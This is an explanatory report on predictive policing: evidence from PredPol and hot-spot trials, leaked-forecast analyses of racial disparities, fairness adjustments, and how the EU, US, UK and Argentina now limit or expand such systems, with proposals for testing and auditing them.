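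Patrolling predicted hot spots need not lead to many arrests. Akpinar and colleagues report that in a Pittsburgh trial, officers made four arrests in 20,000 patrols, while serious violence fell by 24% in places where it was persistent and by 34% in places with a recent flare-up. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the account of the trial, finds that targeting flare-ups spread patrols more fairly around the city, but warns that it might not work as well in a bigger programme. For persistent hot spots, it recommends choosing at random among places with similar risk, so that patrols don't always go to the same streets.

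### 5.9 million leaked forecasts

The Los Angeles trial covered three police divisions, but a much larger set of forecasts became public by accident. Reporters at The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo followed a link on the Los Angeles police website to an unsecured server that held millions of PredPol forecasts. They analysed 5.9 million that the company had sent to 38 American police forces between February 2018 and January 2021.

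The reporters counted the forecasts in each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. In each jurisdiction, they compared the residents of the 5% of block groups with the most forecasts, and of the 5% with the fewest, with the population as a whole. The table shows how many of the 38 jurisdictions had a higher share of each group in those areas than overall:

| Residents | Higher share where forecasts were most frequent | Higher share where they were least frequent |
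| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

Low-income households were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. PredPol's software issued 12,187 forecasts in under two years, about 19 a day, for one block group of 1,810 residents in Jacksonville, Texas. The company said the police there had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat forecasts.

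The pattern was common but not strong. Across all block groups, the typical correlation between the number of forecasts and the Black share of the population was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. For the white share it was −0.26. Ten jurisdictions didn't follow the pattern, in some cases because the software had marked shopping-centre car parks or main roads in wealthier areas.

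Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so comparing whole block groups could hide differences within them. The Markup therefore looked at individual blocks in 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the targeted blocks had higher concentrations of Black and Latino residents than the block group as a whole. In one mostly white block group in Northridge, Los Angeles, every forecast fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino.

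MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete", partly because he said it included forecasts generated after some forces had stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed those forecasts. His more substantial answer was that the software had no information about who lived where, and that some areas received more boxes because residents there reported more crime.

The Markup compared forecasts with population, and its analysis shows clearly that the software did not meet the standard of equal patrols per resident. The analysis can't show whether the software met the standard of patrols in proportion to crime, because it did not compare forecasts with the number of crimes residents reported in each area. The reporters also could not check how many forecasts came true or, in most places, whether officers followed them.

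They did obtain arrest records from 11 forces. The most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, but arrests there were no more frequent on days with a forecast than on days without one. This suggests that the software mostly pointed to places where police were already active, and doesn't show that it increased police activity there. In Elgin, Illinois, the software issued about 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for a low-income housing complex, compared with 154 for a mostly white area four miles away. The deputy police chief said officers were often at the complex because of other police programmes. He described the software as "bias-by-proxy", and his department has stopped using it.

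### Building parity into the forecast

PredPol's founders had examined the racial balance of their own forecasts. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, a 2018 conference paper by Mohler, Raje and colleagues, applied the algorithm to Indianapolis. According to The Markup, the paper found that Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. Differences in crime reporting as large as those in the national survey could explain only a small part of these gaps. The rest could reflect real differences in crime, earlier policing or both.

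The model's usual learning method picks the values of μ, θ and ω that make the recorded crimes most probable. The researchers then changed this method by subtracting a penalty that grows as each group's share of patrols departs from its share of the population, so the model fits the crime records slightly less well but distributes patrols more evenly. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) reports that patrols can match the population, but the forecasts become less accurate and the largest possible reduction in crime gets smaller. The researchers thought the adjusted forecasts might still be more accurate than human ones.

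To give each of the invented neighbourhoods 20 patrols, the police must move five from A, where 72% of marks are correct, to unmarked blocks in B, where only four of the remaining 85 will have a robbery. If they drop five of A's marks at random, the number of robbery blocks with a patrol falls from 24 to about 21. It would fall less if they dropped the least certain marks.

That is a 14% loss of accuracy, but the loss in crime prevented is far smaller in absolute terms. If patrols prevent about a tenth of crime, as in the hot spots trials, they would prevent about 2.1 robberies a week across the two neighbourhoods instead of 2.4. Parity reduces prevention more where patrols prevent more crime.

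PredPol did not adopt the change. MacDonald said it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". The company also did not send the study to its police customers, on the grounds that it was academic work done independently of PredPol. HunchLab took a simpler approach. Its creator, Robert Cheetham, said the company had evened out the number of forecasts each neighbourhood received.

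Later researchers have mostly looked for a compromise. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* presents a method intended to move patrols in ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's patrol software, closer to parity with little loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues propose letting a model miss slightly more true cases in one group than in another, instead of requiring exact equality. The criminologist Andrew Wheeler, in *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*, argues that being able to make such adjustments is a strength of algorithms, as long as people first define fairness. Berk and Elzarka are less hopeful about that step, because they expect the people involved to disagree strongly over the trade-offs.

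### Too little protection

MacDonald makes the opposite complaint, that poor and minority neighbourhoods get too little protection. In the invented example, moving to equal patrols would leave about 48% of A's robbery blocks with a patrol and about 62% of B's. The change would hurt robbery victims in A, who may well belong to the group that parity was meant to help. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent to ignore an accurate forecast for fear of bias.

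Residents can face both heavy policing and poor protection. Semsar and colleagues trace the 2015 protests in Baltimore, which followed Freddie Gray's fatal injury in police custody, to heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests in Black neighbourhoods and to slow responses when people there called for help. Police then pulled back for about a month, arrests dropped, and homicides and shootings rose. The pullback might have caused the rise in violence, but some people blame the large amounts of drugs that looters stole from about 30 pharmacies and clinics during the unrest.

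The argument from protection depends on evidence that the patrols protect people. Hot spots trials provide that evidence for sustained patrols in places with a lot of crime. The Los Angeles trial did not show that PredPol's boxes prevented more crime than the analysts' boxes, so residents who are stopped more often because of a forecast can't be sure they are safer for it. The argument also fails for a district like Usaquén, where much of the crime is missing from the records.

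Critics such as Jay Stanley of the ACLU say that communities with a troubled relationship with the police need resources for basic social needs instead of more patrols. Others object that police behave differently on patrol in different neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, who argues that police use aggressive tactics in Black neighbourhoods that would be politically impossible in white ones. If she is right, equal numbers of patrols would still burden Black neighbourhoods more.

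Officers' conduct on patrol is also easier to change than the crime rate. In the trial in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, training in respectful policing led to many fewer arrests at hot spots, with no sign of more crime. A force could use the same approach in forecast boxes and record every stop there by race, which would provide the data missing from the Los Angeles study.

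## How do governments and police forces now limit or expand these systems?

By late 2026, the European Union had banned some systems that score individuals and a few American cities had banned forecasting software, while the British and American governments were paying for more of these systems. Most of the limits depend on what a system predicts or which data it uses, and few of those in force require police to find out whether the system works.

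### The European ban on scoring people

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, has banned the supply and use of AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone.

Two days later, the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explained how the Commission interprets the ban. The ban exists because the law should judge people on what they have done. The characteristics it refers to include nationality, place of birth, debt, number of children and type of car. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could interpret the ban differently.

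Most cases will turn on the word "solely". Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Other information can also take a system outside the ban, but the Commission wants it to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that a force can't escape by adding a token input. This is how the guidelines treat some typical systems:

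| System | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, car and marital status | Banned |
| Scores children partly on the scores of their siblings and friends | Probably banned |
| Helps an official decide on a prisoner's early release, using past offences and behaviour in prison | Allowed |
| Scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime | Allowed |
| Uses the score of someone's home area to predict whether that person will offend | Treated as a person score, so possibly banned |
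| Predicts tax fraud by companies | Allowed |

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a broader ban that also covered predictions based on location or past criminal behaviour, but negotiations with member states removed both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that systems outside the ban will count as "high-risk", a category with duties on testing, data quality and human oversight. That is broadly right for systems that score people, but the Act's list of high-risk police uses covers only assessments of people and of evidence. Software that maps likely burglary locations, such as PredPol, therefore falls outside both the ban and these duties unless police link its scores to individuals.

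The ban would also miss some of the person lists that American police have used. Chicago's first list would fall outside it because the formula estimated who would be murdered, and the ban covers only predictions that someone will offend. Los Angeles analysts added up points using human-written rules, a method that may not count as AI under the Act. Systems that a government uses exclusively for national security are also exempt.

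### Delays and enforcement in Europe

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police systems and most other stand-alone uses, saying that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up regulators.

Older systems have longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market by December 2027 has to meet the duties only if its maker substantially modifies it, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The grace period covers every unit of the same model, so a police force could buy an unchanged product in 2028 and use it for two years before the duties applied.

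The July amendments also widen the circumstances in which developers may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test for bias, but they do not require such tests. Developers who run one must first consider whether other data would work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

National regulators enforce the ban and have been able to issue fines since August 2025. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies such as the police.

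In a recent Dutch case, the justice ministry intervened instead. The Dutch probation service used a program called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The ministry told the service to fix the program or stop using it. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec in a footnote as an example of the opportunities such systems offer.

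### American cities withdraw

Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The chief, Michel Moore, cited the cost of the pandemic, although the inspector general had already been unable to establish that the software reduced crime. Two months later Santa Cruz, one of PredPol's first customers, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police had suspended the software in 2017, so the ban mainly stops a later chief from bringing it back. Oakland passed a ban in January 2021.

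These ordinances bind only a city's own departments, so they don't stop county, state or federal officers from using forecasts on the same streets. Software banned under one name can also return as a feature of a patrol-management product.

Federal guidance on AI covers federal agencies but not city and county police, who ran most of the programmes described in the earlier sections. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to treat crime forecasting, risk scores for individuals and the long-term tracking of private vehicles as "high-impact" uses of AI. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and their officials can grant waivers.

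States have done little about crime forecasting. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, reports that legislatures and police departments are still developing rules on AI in general. Two of the clearer state laws, in Utah and California, deal with software that drafts police reports. California requires officers to disclose that they used it and to keep the first draft. These laws have some bearing on forecasts because police reports become the crime records that forecasting systems learn from.

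The Department of Homeland Security has been funding new systems. Wilson's *Hacked Data Shines Light on Homeland Security's AI Ambitions* describes leaked records from the department's technology incubator, which include an AI platform meant to use emergency call data from across the country to draw heat maps that predict incidents. Like other forecasts based on calls, these would miss crime in places where people don't call emergency services.

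### Border Patrol and the drivers it picks out

The US Border Patrol has gone furthest in predicting which individuals to stop. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, reported that the agency records number plates across the country and that an algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents then ask local police to stop the car. The officer finds a traffic offence, such as speeding or illegal window tint, and the driver never learns about the tip. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route.

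Police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a delivery driver for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone after Border Patrol said his truck might contain contraband. The officers found none, but arrested him for money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars. His supervisor said the money came from customers who paid in cash. Prosecutors never charged him, and they eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck. His employer estimated the legal costs at $20,000.

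In September 2026 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that the agency's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also use financial data to look for people worth searching. The teams pass the names to local police without suspecting the people of any specific crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* summarises the main example, from May 2026. An analyst reviewed a man's arrest history and saw "financial activity patterns" that they associated with drug dealing. The analyst told a Montana Highway Patrol sergeant, who stopped the man's car and gave an obstructed number plate as the official reason. Officers tested the man's blood, charged him with driving under the influence, and later charged him with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it.

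The tip led to drugs on that occasion, but nobody outside the agency can tell how many other tips led only to a roadside search. 404 Media identified teams in two of the 20 sectors, Spokane and Laredo, and the agency would not say whether there were more.

Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, says that federal law, the constitution and strict internal policies govern its plate readers, and that the readers help disrupt criminal networks. It refused to tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants. It may not need them, because since a 1976 Supreme Court case about bank records, American law has given people less protection for information they hand to a third party such as a bank. Courts have also generally allowed police to record number plates on public roads, although the law professor Andrew Ferguson told Tau and Burke that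 courts have begun to question very large-scale surveillance.

Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency after the 2025 investigation to ask for details of the plate readers, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an analysis by the American privacy group EPIC, called in October 2026 for lawmakers to limit federal agencies' use of predictive policing. The budget office's right of appeal is of little use here, since a driver who thinks he was stopped for a dirty number plate has no reason to appeal a prediction.

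### Britain pays for maps and AI

Britain is expanding its use of both crime mapping and AI, and it has no equivalent of the EU ban. In August 2025 the government announced an interactive crime map of England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030, with an initial £4 million for prototypes. The map would combine records from police, councils and social services, and include the behaviour of known offenders. Including that behaviour makes it harder to separate forecasting places from scoring people. Under the Commission's reading of the EU ban, a system that used the map's scores in a prediction about a named person would count as scoring that person.

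In a January 2026 white paper on police reform, the UK government announced Police.AI, a national centre for AI in policing, with £115 million over three years to test tools and spread them to all 43 forces in England and Wales. The government also promised a public register of the AI that forces use and the checks they have made on it. *The predictors of police demand* (2026), a Home Office review of existing research, came out in July and is part of the same effort to anticipate where police will be needed.

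Amnesty International called for a ban on these systems in its February 2025 report *Automated Racism*. The report found that 32 British forces had used forecasts about places and 11 had used predictions about individuals. Amnesty's main objection is that the data come from policing, above all stop and search, that already falls more heavily on Black people and poor areas, so the systems send officers back to the same communities. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that hot spot patrols are the foundation of community policing and a sensible use of limited resources.

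The two sides are partly talking about different things. Amnesty's total counts both simple hot spot maps and forecasting software. The trials give good support to patrols at lasting hot spots, but much less to the 11 forces' predictions about individuals. In 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned predictive policing, but the House of Commons passed the bill without it.

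Campaigners have also objected to a Ministry of Justice project that used police and probation data to study who might commit murder. The group Statewatch obtained documents about it in 2025. The ministry said the work was only research and used data on people with convictions.

### Argentina

In July 2024 Argentina's security ministry issued Resolution 710, creating an artificial intelligence unit and instructing it to use machine learning on historical crime data to predict future crimes. The unit's other tasks include monitoring social media, running facial recognition on live camera footage and patrolling with drones. The resolution cites the United States, China, Britain, India and others as already using such technology, but does not require the predictions to pass any test.

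In 2022 a judge in Argentina suspended the city of Buenos Aires's facial recognition system, which was meant to find fugitives, after evidence emerged that officials had looked up the biometric data of many people who were not wanted by the authorities.

### Testing a system before buying it

An independent test before purchase can show whether a system predicts what its makers say it does. West Midlands Police in England led a Home Office-funded project to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife for the first time. The developers first estimated the model's accuracy at about 75%, but in 2020 they found a coding error, and the corrected figure was below 20%. The force had not yet used the model on anyone, and an outside committee was reviewing it and publishing its papers. If the force had skipped that stage, officers might have visited people based on faulty predictions.

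Place forecasts are cheap to test. The software runs for two months without officers seeing the results, as in Kent, and an outsider compares the number of crimes inside its boxes with the number inside boxes drawn from last year's crime map. In Plainfield, a two-month test would have shown how rarely the software's forecasts came true before the town paid for it.

The buyer also needs a contract that lets an outsider examine the model. Chicago's police never obtained the algorithm behind their list. A good result shows only that the model is accurate, as Kent found.

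### Publishing the forecasts

Outsiders could check PredPol's forecasts in 38 jurisdictions only because someone had left them on an unsecured server. If the forecasts had been published, readers would have noticed within weeks that the software was repeatedly flagging one part of Jacksonville, Texas. Residents of Elgin's low-income housing complex could also have seen how often the software flagged their homes.

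Police object that burglars could read published forecasts. Publishing them a month late would mostly solve this where the predicted areas change daily, but would work less well for software that marks the same corners all year. The forecasts also need to come with crime reports for the same places and dates, so readers can see whether crime justified the patrols.

Police can't publish lists of people in the same way, as the leak of London's gang list showed. A force can still publish how many people it has scored, when it last updated the scores and how many of those people were later convicted of violence. In Chicago, that would have revealed that nobody had updated the scores for more than two years. The EU's rules for high-risk AI will require police systems to be listed in an official database, but in a section closed to the public.

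### Auditing stops and arrests

An audit of stops shows whom officers stop and how often they find what the prediction led them to expect. Border Patrol's travel patterns need one because the only two estimates of their accuracy differ widely, and no published figures exist to test either. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that 85% of his targets had contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, who had held a driver for over an hour on a tip and found nothing, said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". The driver's lawyers took this to describe most of the department's searches. The two men worked in different places and may have been counting different things.

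The usual paperwork would mislead an auditor. Suppose agents send 200 tips in a month and police find drugs after 20 of them. The 20 arrests produce court files, while the other 180 tips appear, if at all, as warnings for a broken light. Anyone who studied only the court files would conclude that the tips were always right, and an algorithm trained on those files would make the same error. The Montana stop was recorded as a stop for an obstructed plate. An audit therefore has to start from the agency's full list of tips, including those that turned up no drugs, and compare them with ordinary traffic stops.

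Police officers in New York had to record a reason for each stop, so researchers could later tell which kinds of stop had any effect on crime. The Los Angeles trial of PredPol lacked such records, so researchers couldn't tell from it whether the forecasts had exposed more innocent people to stops.

### Recording where officers went

If crime falls in a forecast area, the police need to know whether anyone patrolled it. The inspector general in Los Angeles had only inconsistent records, while Plainfield's logs were good enough to show that officers rarely went to the forecast areas.

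Location records from officers' radios or cars are the best evidence of where police patrol, and economists used them to measure the effect of extra patrols in Essex. A force also needs these records to correct its crime data for the effect of where it sends officers.

The records also have to cover places the software did not mark. If a force logs only visits to forecast boxes, it can't tell whether officers would have gone there anyway, or which neighbourhoods lost patrols as a result. Location data can't show what officers did when they arrived. Two patrols may each spend 15 minutes on the same block, one parked in view and the other searching teenagers, and only the stop records for those minutes will show the difference.
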